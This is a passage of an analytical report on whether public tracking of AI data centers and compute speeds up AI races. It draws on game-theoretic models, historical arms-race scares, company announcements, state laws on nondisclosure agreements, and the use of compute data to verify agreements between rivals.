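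Fudenberg and Koh point out that some of their results depend on the danger ending when the firms stop. If a finished technology remained dangerous, the outcome would depend on how fast the danger grows. A severe but constant risk wouldn't stop the race, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect. The results also depend on stopping being permanent, a strange assumption for AI companies, which could start training again the next day.

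### Seeing a rival speed up

Fudenberg and Koh's next paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), drops the assumption that stopping is permanent. Two firms now choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level that safety research can handle, and the danger grows the further capability exceeds that level. Firms that move together at speed *g* are "pacing", and firms that go at full speed are "racing".

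The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this in a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would make racing exactly as attractive as it is under the actual, changing risk. They compare it with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − *g*) × (own gain − rival's harm)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*) × own gain

Below the lower cutoff, the firms gain too much from racing to keep pacing. Above the upper cutoff, if strategies depend only on the current state of the race, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at full speed whatever happens is not. Between the cutoffs both are possible, so two firms could race even though each would be better off if both paced. With an own gain of 2, a rival's harm of 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier.

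To study secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model stays inside the company for a fixed time before it is deployed, and that rivals learn about it only then. A firm that breaks the arrangement can race in secret for the length of this lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a lead equal to

lag × (1 − *g*)

and the rival can't win it back, because neither firm can go faster than full speed. The longer the lag, the more tempting this is.

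The length of the lag decides the outcome only when the danger is intermediate. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails even with a very short lag, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. In between, pacing works only if the lag is shorter than some maximum. With the rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate, the paper's equation gives these maximum lags:

| Disaster rate | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
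|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |

The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the pattern matters. Cutting the lag from 0.5 to 0.2 would make pacing possible at a disaster rate of 0.75. It would make no difference at 0.9, where firms could already pace, or at 0.6, where they still couldn't.

Shorter lags also don't guarantee pacing. Racing together remains an equilibrium however short the lag before firms learn about each other. If each firm expects the other to race, better information will only confirm that the other is racing.

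Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside organization such as METR, which tests AI models, could serve as an "embedded evaluator" and track research inside the company. Such an evaluator could see a new model months before its release, whereas public tracking by satellite shows only the building where the company might be training it.

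### Why the models disagree

| Model | What each side decides | Can a rival respond? | What becomes visible | Effect of seeing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety level, once | No | Capabilities | More danger in a close race, less with a large lead |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safety level, once | No | Capabilities | Usually less danger, unless rivalry is intense and small leads decide the race |
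| *Racing to Ruin* | When to stop for good | Yes, after a delay | That a rival has stopped | Usually less danger, but sometimes more if trust is low |
| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Speed, at every moment | Yes, after a delay | A rival's progress | Makes pacing possible at intermediate risk |

Theoretical models disagree mostly because some let rivals respond to each other and others don't. In a one-off race, a firm can use information about its rival only to decide how many corners to cut, because it has no later chance to reward restraint or punish cheating. In an ongoing race, a firm can slow down on the condition that its rival does too, and it needs information to know whether the rival has. AI companies train one system after another and can change their plans in between, so models of ongoing races are closer to their situation. The one-off models would fit better if a single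 breakthrough gave the winner a permanent advantage, since the losers could not then respond.

Trust matters mainly in the dynamic models. In Armstrong's model, all teams are rational and know that the others are too, so the danger comes entirely from teams following their own interests. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms that trusted each other completely would stop by a certain point if they could see each other clearly. Extra transparency is harmful only if firms doubt each other.

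In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable a rival is, which is fixed during the race, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, firms learn what a rival is doing. A published compute stock mostly shows how capable a company is, not whether it is holding back. So the case for transparency in the two newer papers doesn't automatically apply to public tracking. A tracker that recorded whether construction had stopped would come closer to showing what a rival is doing, although firms could still race with the chips they already had.

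These results are about hypothetical players with simplified preferences, so they can show that an effect is possible but not how large it is in the real world. Experiments and past arms races are a better guide to its size.

### Compute isn't capability

All of these models concern capability or progress, and trackers measure neither. A published compute figure would have roughly the effects described above if compute were a good proxy for capability, but there are several reasons to think it is a fairly poor one.

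Jensen and colleagues are unusual in modeling compute directly. They assume that performance is proportional to compute raised to some power, and that a company's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. In one of their examples the power is 0.5, so quadrupling compute doubles performance. With that power, a company with four times as much compute as its only rival has a 67% chance of winning, rather than the 80% that its share of the compute would suggest. Its chance falls to 59% if it spends half of its compute on safety while the rival spends everything on performance. The published compute figures would be the same in both cases.

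Real companies also use most of their chips for things other than a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides a company's compute between serving customers, capability research and safety research. In its full-speed scenario, whose numbers are assumptions rather than forecasts, half the compute goes to capability research and 5% to safety. If a company cut the capability share to 25%, an AI better than any human scientist would arrive in about 22 months instead of 18. A company could shift that share in either direction without adding or removing chips, and outsiders would not see the change.

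Gan also finds that if every company published its research findings at once, competing companies would slow down to the pace they would choose together, because none of them could get ahead. Sharing findings has this effect by removing the prize for being first, so the result doesn't support public tracking of chip counts, which leaves the prize in place and only shows who is likely to win it. Gan makes a similar distinction for monitoring safety spending, which also doesn't make research findings public.

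Errors in published figures also matter, because in Armstrong's model a leader can be safe only if the follower believes the lead is real. Estimates for a single site can be so far off that a small published lead could really be a tie or even a deficit. Error is much less likely to explain a very large gap, such as the one between Colossus 2 and Horinger. Public compute data is therefore more reliable for large leads, which tend to calm a race, than for close races, where a small error could mislead both sides. The effect depends on how people respond to uncertainty. A government that fears it is behind may well assume the worst figure in the range.

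Mistakes would be especially harmful under an arrangement like the one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In the intermediate cases where the lag matters, two firms go slowly because each will race forever if it catches the other going faster. Suppose one firm opens a new data center to serve more customers while its research continues at the agreed pace. If the other firm sees the building and concludes that the first has started to race, it will start racing too.

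## In practice, have published capacity figures sped up races?

In 1909 British leaders wrongly took a few early orders for German battleships as the start of a faster buildup. The naval race between the two countries is a good test of the effects of publishing capacity figures because Germany announced its building program years ahead. Its Fleet Laws fixed the size of the navy, and the totals were public. In July 1910 a speaker told the House of Commons that Germany was to have 38 battleships, 20 armored cruisers, 38 small cruisers and 144 destroyers by 1920, according to Hansard (1910), the official record of debates.

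### The 1909 naval scare

The British worked out from the published timetable that Germany would have at most 13 modern battleships and battle cruisers in spring 1912, when Britain would have 18. Late in 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, heard that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of schedule and was already collecting materials for them. The historian Seligmann writes in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that the British now feared Germany would have 17 ships, or even 21.

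In March 1909, Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, told the Commons that Britain no longer knew how fast Germany was building warships (The Spectator, 1909). Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, thought Germany might have 25 dreadnoughts by July 1912. Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts the year before and now ordered eight.

The extra German ships never appeared. Germany had nine in service in April 1912, and its thirteenth entered service that October. The published timetable had been more accurate than the rumors, but British leaders had stopped trusting it and had no way to check it.

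Suspected secrecy caused the panic, but what Britain could see of German shipbuilding helped make it possible. British naval intelligence did something like public tracking. It read German parliamentary debates, press notices of ship launches and shipbuilding magazines, and naval attachés toured the yards. In 1906 one attaché estimated that Germany could build nine battleships and three battle cruisers in two years and nine months. Seligmann considers this knowledge of German capacity necessary for the crisis, but it wasn't sufficient, since Britain watched the capacity grow for more than a year without panicking. McKenna said that the Admiralty had known all about the expansion of German shipyards and of Krupp, which made the guns, in the winter of 1907–8, but had no sign then that Germany meant to build early (Hansard (1909)).

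The published program also drove much ordinary shipbuilding. Britain's policy was to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined, so every ship a rival announced could prompt a British order. McKenna admitted that other powers set the limits of the British navy. No government or company is known to have such a formal rule for AI chips, so an automatic response to published numbers is less likely.

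Historians disagree about how sincere the panic was. David Lloyd George, then in charge of the budget, dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", and some historians think the Admiralty exploited the scare to get more ships. Seligmann argues that the Admiralty did receive intelligence about early orders. If the skeptics are right, the navy wanted the ships anyway and would have found another number to justify them.

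### The missile gap

In August 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears by boasting that one factory had produced 250 missiles in a year. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

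The estimates fell as evidence came in. In early 1960 the agencies expected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, and in June 1961 they estimated 50 to 100 launchers. By September, after satellites had photographed the likely launch sites, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. The true number seems to have been about four, so the 1958 forecast was too high by a factor of roughly a hundred.

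By then the American build-up was well under way. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress to double the capacity for producing Minuteman missiles and to speed up the building of missile submarines. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said in a 1967 speech that the Soviet Union had had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, so the United States had to allow for the worst. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, it would not have needed such a large arsenal. McNamara was defending his own record, but his account fits the naval case, in which one side also knew that its rival had the factories but did not know what the rival meant to do with them.

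The satellite photographs didn't stop the build-up, however, and making the truth public may have done harm. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead. Some historians think this public humiliation was one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba the following year. Publishing an accurate figure can therefore alarm the country that is behind, even if it reassures its rival.

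Both cases are famous because the fears turned out to be exaggerated. A race in which accurate figures led both sides to build more would be harder to notice, so these two examples probably overstate the harm of secrecy relative to openness.

### Companies' own announcements

Companies' announcements resemble Khrushchev's boasts more closely than the trackers' estimates do. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. He named two clusters, Prometheus and Hyperion, and said Hyperion could grow to 5 GW. The same month Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would have well over a million AI chips running by the end of the year. Within days Elon Musk said xAI was aiming for the equivalent of 50 million H100s within five years, more than three times what Epoch AI later estimated the whole world had in January 2026.

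These posts reached far more people than any database of chillers and substations. Zuckerberg promised more compute per researcher than any competitor, which mainly interests researchers he wanted to hire. Investors may want to see that a company is serious, and a competitor might give up if it thinks it can't keep pace. Executives have a reason to exaggerate to all three groups. A company that takes a rival's target literally could overbuild for the same reason Kennedy did. Independent estimates of the capacity actually running help prevent this.

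Zuckerberg's post also contains one of the clearest connections between a tracker and a race. He cited a SemiAnalysis report that Meta was on track to be the first AI lab with a cluster of more than 1 GW. So at least one chief executive had noticed a tracker's ranking and welcomed being first. But Meta had already decided to build the cluster, and he used the ranking to advertise that decision.

Executives more often justify spending by citing a general fear of falling behind. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai of Google told investors that the risk of underinvesting was much greater than the risk of overinvesting, without citing a figure for any rival's chips. OpenAI did use a rival's capacity as an argument in October 2025, when it urged the White House to close an "electron gap" with China. It said China had added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 GW, and it asked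 for 100 GW of new capacity a year. The argument closely resembles the one about the missile gap, though its numbers were accurate. But those numbers were ordinary power plant statistics, which governments and energy agencies publish anyway.

### DeepSeek's low number

In January 2025, a published training figure caused a large market reaction. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported a month earlier that the main training run of its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. The run used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 57 days. DeepSeek stated clearly that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. But when it released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, many people took $5.6 million as the whole cost of catching up with the leading American labs. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27.

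American companies didn't cut their spending plans, which suggests that low compute figures don't slow races. By early February, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had announced plans to spend a combined $320 billion or so in 2025, far more than the year before. Microsoft and Meta had given their figures before the crash and didn't withdraw them. Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor, promised to bring forward some releases, and said that compute mattered more than ever. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

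Altman's promise is direct evidence that the news sped up at least one company's schedule. But Altman was responding to a good, cheap model that anyone could try, so we can't tell how much the training figure added. That figure also came from DeepSeek itself, and outside analysts made it less alarming. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the headline figure. The two numbers measure different things, which many readers had missed.

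### The same lead, read both ways

Estimates of China's compute have mostly shown a large American lead. In mid-2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, claimed that China was "very, very close" behind. Blablová and Rahman (2025) replied with production figures in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter. Huawei had reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia had legally delivered about a million chips to China. Developers had used Western hardware to train over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Blablová and Rahman expected China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. Huang had a commercial interest in the matter, since he was trying to get permission to sell chips to China at the time. The Admiralty also had an informant with a commercial interest in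 1906, a man whose company made naval guns, and the navy's controller asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source".

Someone who accepts these estimates can conclude that the United States has time to be careful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that democracies could use part of a clear lead to learn how their models work before building much stronger ones. But this argument for restraint also gave a reason to hold China back, and Amodei wanted strict export controls to protect the lead.

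Others treat the lead as something to extend. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) write in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that many people in Washington believed the United States could "lock in" its advantage, a belief they consider hubris. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States leads China "and will continue to do so". Rendall and colleagues think the United States should avoid provoking China, which they say doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. A published chip count would settle only part of that disagreement.

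Chinese researchers know about the gap too. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Speakers there put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap might be widening because American companies had strong models they hadn't released. Secrecy therefore made the American lead look bigger to him, as it had made German and Soviet forces look bigger to their rivals.

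Goujon and colleagues say that China has responded to its shortage of compute by concentrating on using AI throughout its economy, though it hasn't given up on the most advanced models. This is weak evidence for the theory that a large visible gap can calm the side that is behind, because China can't buy or make enough chips to match the United States, whatever it knows about American data centers.

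### China's $295 billion plan

Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported on June 9 that Beijing intended to spend around 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centers. According to Reuters' account in The Standard, *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026), the plan was at an early stage, and domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the technology. Bloomberg presented the plan as part of an ambition to overtake the United States, so it could easily be taken for a response to the American build-up.

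Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) noted that Chinese officials had announced the same total in January 2025. Epoch AI opened its data-center database ten months later, so the database can't have prompted the plan. Trivium also considered the amount small. It comes to about $60 billion a year, or 8% of the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies were set to invest in 2026. That comparison is a bit unfair to China. According to Interfax's *КНР за пять лет вложит $295 млрд в строительство национальной сети дата-центров*, the plan leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent and could grow to 5 trillion yuan or more with the power grid included. Even 5 trillion yuan would be only about $150 billion a year.

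The Chinese government publishes a number that Americans could find more alarming. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts the country's AI computing capacity in June 2026 at 2,185 × 10^18 operations per second, up 177% in a year. If these are 16-bit operations, that equals about 2.2 million H100s. The growth rate is frightening on its own, but the total is fairly reassuring to anyone who can compare it with an independent estimate of American compute.

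### A race between 338 people

Unlike historical cases, an experiment can show what would happen with more or less information. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the closest experiment to this question, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each played a company racing against one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 points.

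The winner could still lose everything. The chance of this setback was

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

and the maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60% chance of ending up with nothing.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. People in the 90% group played Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the clearest was imitation. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.3 times higher if the opponent had just done so.

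The evidence for the effect in the title is much weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by about a third. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimate is reversed, with those ahead more likely to play it again. The design also gave players who were behind an extra reason to take risks, since only players who won or tied could suffer the setback. A company losing a real AI race could still be harmed by a disaster it helped to cause.

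The researchers acknowledge that the main findings were exploratory, that the game was short and simple, and that the associations don't prove that one round's choice caused the next. They also note that a setback in the game hurt only the player, while real failures can hurt people outside the race. The most serious limitation for public tracking is that every player always saw the opponent's progress, payoff, accumulated risk and last choice. Testing the effect of publication would require a second group that couldn't see them. Players also saw whether their opponent was being careful, which satellite images of a data center can't show. If imitation is as strong outside the laboratory, it would matter a lot whether companies could see each other's precautions, but the experiment doesn't show whether hiding them would help or hurt.

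### How much of the build-up is due to trackers?

Customer demand is probably a bigger cause of the build-up than rivals' chip counts. Throughout 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and Google told investors that demand for their cloud services exceeded what they could supply. Lin said that meeting daily demand took up most of Alibaba's compute and left little for research. A company that is short of compute has good reason to build more, even if it knows nothing about its competitors' data centers.

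Companies have usually sounded the alarm about a competitor because of a product it released. Google declared a "code red" in December 2022 after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and OpenAI declared its own three years later after Google released Gemini 3. Benchmark scores and user numbers are direct evidence that a rival is catching up, unlike chip counts, which indicate only that it could.

The timing doesn't support the critics' case either. Musk's first Colossus cluster, the $500 billion Stargate project and China's 2 trillion yuan plan were all public before Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025. SemiAnalysis and Epoch's older datasets were already available, so public tracking could have influenced these projects somewhat. But the people behind them could also learn what competitors were doing from suppliers, bankers and newly hired engineers.

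Nobody can reliably quantify how much trackers have contributed, but their effect on company spending is probably very small. The effect could be larger in politics, because officials do respond to talk of gaps and few of them can check the figures with a chip supplier. Rankings also give data center owners a title to compete for, as Zuckerberg's post showed, although first place on a list is little reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on a data center.

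## What does public tracking do for accountability?

People also use public tracking for purposes unrelated to racing, smuggling or attacks. Residents and local officials want to know what a company is building and whether it complies with its permits. Grid planners have to forecast electricity demand, and investors want to know whether projects are on schedule. Journalists and legislators check what companies tell them.

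In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their local area. In a Pew Research Center survey that ended in August, 54% thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Both figures appear on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*, a free map that combines 96 sites from Epoch AI's database with eight projects that met local opposition or that developers cancelled.

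The map also shows a risk of letting anyone reuse the data, because it seems to have confused IT power with total site power. AIAIAI.FYI labels every figure as total site power, but the 946 MW it gives for Colossus 2 is what Epoch AI listed as IT power, which excludes cooling. The planned figures do appear to include cooling. For Abilene, the map gives 824 MW now and 1,154 MW by November 1, 2026. The second figure is 1.4 times the first, which matches the ratio of total power to IT power (PUE) that Epoch AI assumes there. A resident would conclude that the site still had 330 MW to add, when it may already be finished.

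### Ajman: the steel that wasn't there

Khazna, a company that builds data centers in the Middle East, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists compared the company's announcements with satellite images. The first announcement was accurate. A free image taken the day before it, with pixels ten meters across, shows the outline of the site and freshly disturbed ground.

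On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

Khazna had also promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after breaking ground. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build, so an investor could have doubted this date without any photographs. In the April update, Khazna itself changed the date to a much more realistic December 2026 for the first phase. The federation reports no correction of the claim about steel.

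### Colossus: 15 turbines or 35?

xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis provides a better example of publicity changing what a company did. According to the federation, xAI had permission in 2024 for 15 temporary gas turbines. In spring 2025, photographs taken from a plane for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and in July it won approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

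The federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation, but xAI relied on an exemption for turbines that stay in place for less than a year, so their legality was disputed. The complaints may not have been the only reason for the removal. By May 2025 the local utility was supplying the site with 150 MW, and xAI needed fewer turbines once it had grid power. Still, the photographs gave residents a number to compare with the permit, and the company ended up within the limit.

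The photographs came from a commissioned flight, not a public tracker. The federation points out that a satellite image would also have shown the turbines. But somebody would have had to buy the image and count them. A count at one site can also miss equipment nearby. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI noted that xAI had put turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

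The federation also used Colossus to test whether images can show how much grid power a site gets. A new substation looked about as large as one that the utility had planned at 150 MW, so the federation inferred that the new one could also supply 150 MW. This matched the utility's own figure, but the test wasn't blind, because the utility had announced that figure five months before the satellite image in the study. The older substation was also providing 142 MW rather than the planned 150 MW.

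### What residents don't hear in time

Satellite trackers usually find a data center too late to help residents decide whether they want it. A May 2024 image of Ajman shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, and nobody could have told from it that a data center was coming. All the Epoch AI sites on AIAIAI.FYI's map were already operating or under construction. By that stage, local officials have normally approved the project and may have negotiated tax breaks.

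Residents who read a planning agenda may not recognize an AI data center project. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center* describes Project Sail in Coweta County, Georgia, which began with a request to rezone rural land as "light industrial". It is now a plan for nine buildings with more than four million square feet. The public first associated the project with Atlas Development, but the large real-estate company Prologis is now developing it. Companies often buy land through an unfamiliar limited liability company, partly because sellers would raise their prices sharply if they knew who the buyer was.

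Local officials who know about a data center project often can't discuss it because they or their local government have signed a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which promises the developer to keep details confidential. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against these agreements, reports in *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed one. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reported that NDAs covered four of the state's seven major projects, and that some officials had known about projects more than a year in advance.

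Developers have ordinary reasons for secrecy. *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) reports that while developers compare sites, they don't want competing towns to know which properties they are considering. They also want to protect possible tenants' names, financing terms and engineering designs. Some say they need NDAs to avoid breaking insider-trading rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments are wrapped in secrecy*. Another explanation, from Public Citizen's *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, is that companies know how unpopular data centers are. The secrecy doesn't always work, because construction workers "tell the whole town", as a consultant who helps developers talk to residents told Saxena.

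Some companies have given up NDAs under pressure. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using them with local governments. Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice, and OpenAI made a similar pledge in November. Saxena points out that these promises don't always cover partners and contractors. One OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

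### The state laws of 2026

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills against these nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reports that only Delaware's had passed a legislature by late August. *Senate Bill 312* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would stop state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that keep the public from learning about planned or existing data centers of 100 MW or more. *DE SB312* (LegiScan, 2026) records votes of 20–0 in the Senate and 37–3 in the House, but lists the bill only as enrolled, the stage before the governor acts. The governor signed a package of bills affecting data centers on August 26, but *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (Delaware Governor's Office, 2026) describes it as a package on energy costs. Senate Bill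 312 may therefore not be law.

Pennsylvania acted faster because its governor, Josh Shapiro, used an executive order, which a later governor can revoke. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office (2026) says that Executive Order 2026-05 prohibits NDAs for data center projects. MeriTalk (2026) describes the ban more narrowly, as applying to agencies under the governor, so a township could presumably still sign an NDA. But the Columbia Gorge News reports that developers can't use NDAs to hide which company will occupy a site or where its power will come from. Developers who don't comply lose a sales tax exemption and can't get state approval. The order's new requirements apply to proposed data centers above 25 MW.

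In October, the New Jersey Senate passed S-4304, which would ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). Florida's new law, SB 484, makes data centers pay for their own utilities but still allows secret agreements with state agencies, Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported. Earlier versions of the Florida legislation included a discussion of nondisclosure agreements, according to FSU College of Law's *Data Centers and Infrastructure*. In North Dakota, the governor joined business groups in opposing a ban, Beach (2026) reported in *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*.

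California required companies to report more. Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data center bills on September 21, according to CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*. AB 2469 deals with disclosing water use. AB 1577 deals with reporting, and as introduced it required the state's Energy Commission to set up a process for data center owners, according to Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting*. SB 887 ends exemptions from environmental review, so every project will need at least an initial study, as Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws* (2026) explains. These laws could produce information that satellite photographs can't, such as how much water a site uses in a year.

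The official summary of Delaware's bill mentions no exemption for security. Sponsors in other states who have promised exceptions have mostly talked about trade secrets, as in Wisconsin. In Minnesota, Representative Emma Greenman said that her bill, HF 4007, wouldn't upset existing rules on "trade secrets and non-public information", according to Minnesota Women's Press' *How Policy Around Data Centers and NDAs Are Moving at the Minnesota Legislature*. The lack of a security exemption probably matters less than it seems, because a ban on NDAs stops officials from promising secrecy but doesn't necessarily make them publish every document. State open-records laws also generally let them withhold security plans.

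### Who needs an exact location?

Some of these users could manage with much less than a public map of every site.

| User | Question | Detail needed | Would a confidential report to a regulator be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | What is going up nearby, and does it keep to its permits? | Exact site | Only if they trust the regulator |
| Local officials | Should we approve it, and on what terms? | Exact site, before approval | For officials, but not for their voters |
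| Grid planners | How much power, where and when? | Connection point | Yes |
| Investors | Is the project on schedule? | Dated progress at a named site | No |
| Journalists | Are the company's claims true? | Exact site | No |
| State legislators | How much power and water will the industry use? | Regional totals | Yes, if the regulator publishes totals |

Grid planners have the most urgent problem but probably the least need for public tracking. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement in its capacity auction for 2028–29. But developers have to tell a utility how much power they want, which is better information than an estimate based on cooling fans. The utility may not know which projects are real. Shapiro described most of Pennsylvania's more than 100 proposals as speculative, and only five data centers there had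 the permits they needed to operate. Dated images can help show which developers have started building, though planners could also get this information by visiting the sites.

Legislators mostly work with totals. A federal laboratory estimated that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Lawmakers can use that range to debate who should pay for new power lines without knowing the address of any data center.

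Confidential reports work less well for residents, as Memphis shows. The local regulator could have counted the turbines itself and may well have known the number. A private report from xAI would have put the regulator under no pressure to act. Residents could press for action because they had the permit and a photograph, which were useful only because they concerned a particular site.

A national map is less useful to people in Memphis, who already know where Colossus is, than to a town that is considering a new project and wants to see how the same developer behaved elsewhere. Investors can also use the map to compare a company's promises with its progress at several sites.

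### Do the maps help opponents?

Supporters of data center construction can object that detailed maps mainly help its opponents. The opposition is strong. In November 2026, candidates who wanted to halt or restrict new data centers won elections in Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Arizona, according to Saxena, and at least 14 Ohio municipalities adopted bans or limits. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers above 20 MW in June, according to the North Dakota Legislature, though it still needed the governor's signature. If public data makes such campaigns more effective, it could slow American construction more than it helps any foreign rival.

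The usual reply is that residents have a right to know, because the project draws on their water and power and may receive tax breaks at their expense. This seems right to the extent that officials make decisions on residents' behalf. A town that turns down a project after seeing accurate figures has used them properly, even if the developer is unhappy.

Secrecy may also create opposition. Speakers at the conference that Saxena covered attributed part of the dissent to NDAs. A recent CBS News/YouGov poll found that unfamiliarity with data centers contributed to people's unease about having one nearby. More information might therefore calm people, but Pew's figures got worse in a year when public tracking was expanding quickly. Neither poll can separate the effect of maps from that of electricity bills or news coverage.

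The right to know is a weaker argument for publishing estimates of a data center's compute than of its power. Power affects the neighbors, who have to live with the turbines and may end up paying for a substation. Two of Google's buildings in Omaha have the same estimated power but very different amounts of compute, and that difference would hardly matter to anyone living next door.

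## Can shared compute data support agreements between rivals?

If two governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know how many chips the other had in its data centers, to check that it was keeping its promise. Compute is an obvious thing to limit because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and the largest clusters need buildings and power supplies that anyone can photograph. In some models of AI races, rivals can hold back if they see each other's progress soon enough. Whether compute data could help depends on what the agreement limits and what else the data reveals.

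### What the parties would need to know

A cap on compute needs a baseline, the amount each side holds when the agreement begins, and public tracking can supply only a rough one. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its database still consists mostly of American sites, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance it. Adding up the listed sites would therefore miss much of China's compute. ChinaTalk's estimate covers more but ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. Even with better data, the parties would have to agree on whose total should include the chips Chinese firms rent abroad, which may amount to around a million H100e.

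The parties would also have to notice large new sites, and public tracking is much more useful for this. Satellite images can follow a site's construction, as they did at Ajman. Before the roof goes on, an image of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the building will hold, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Images can also show that work has stopped, as Epoch AI found when Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in January 2025. A government that had promised to stop building could offer such images as evidence.

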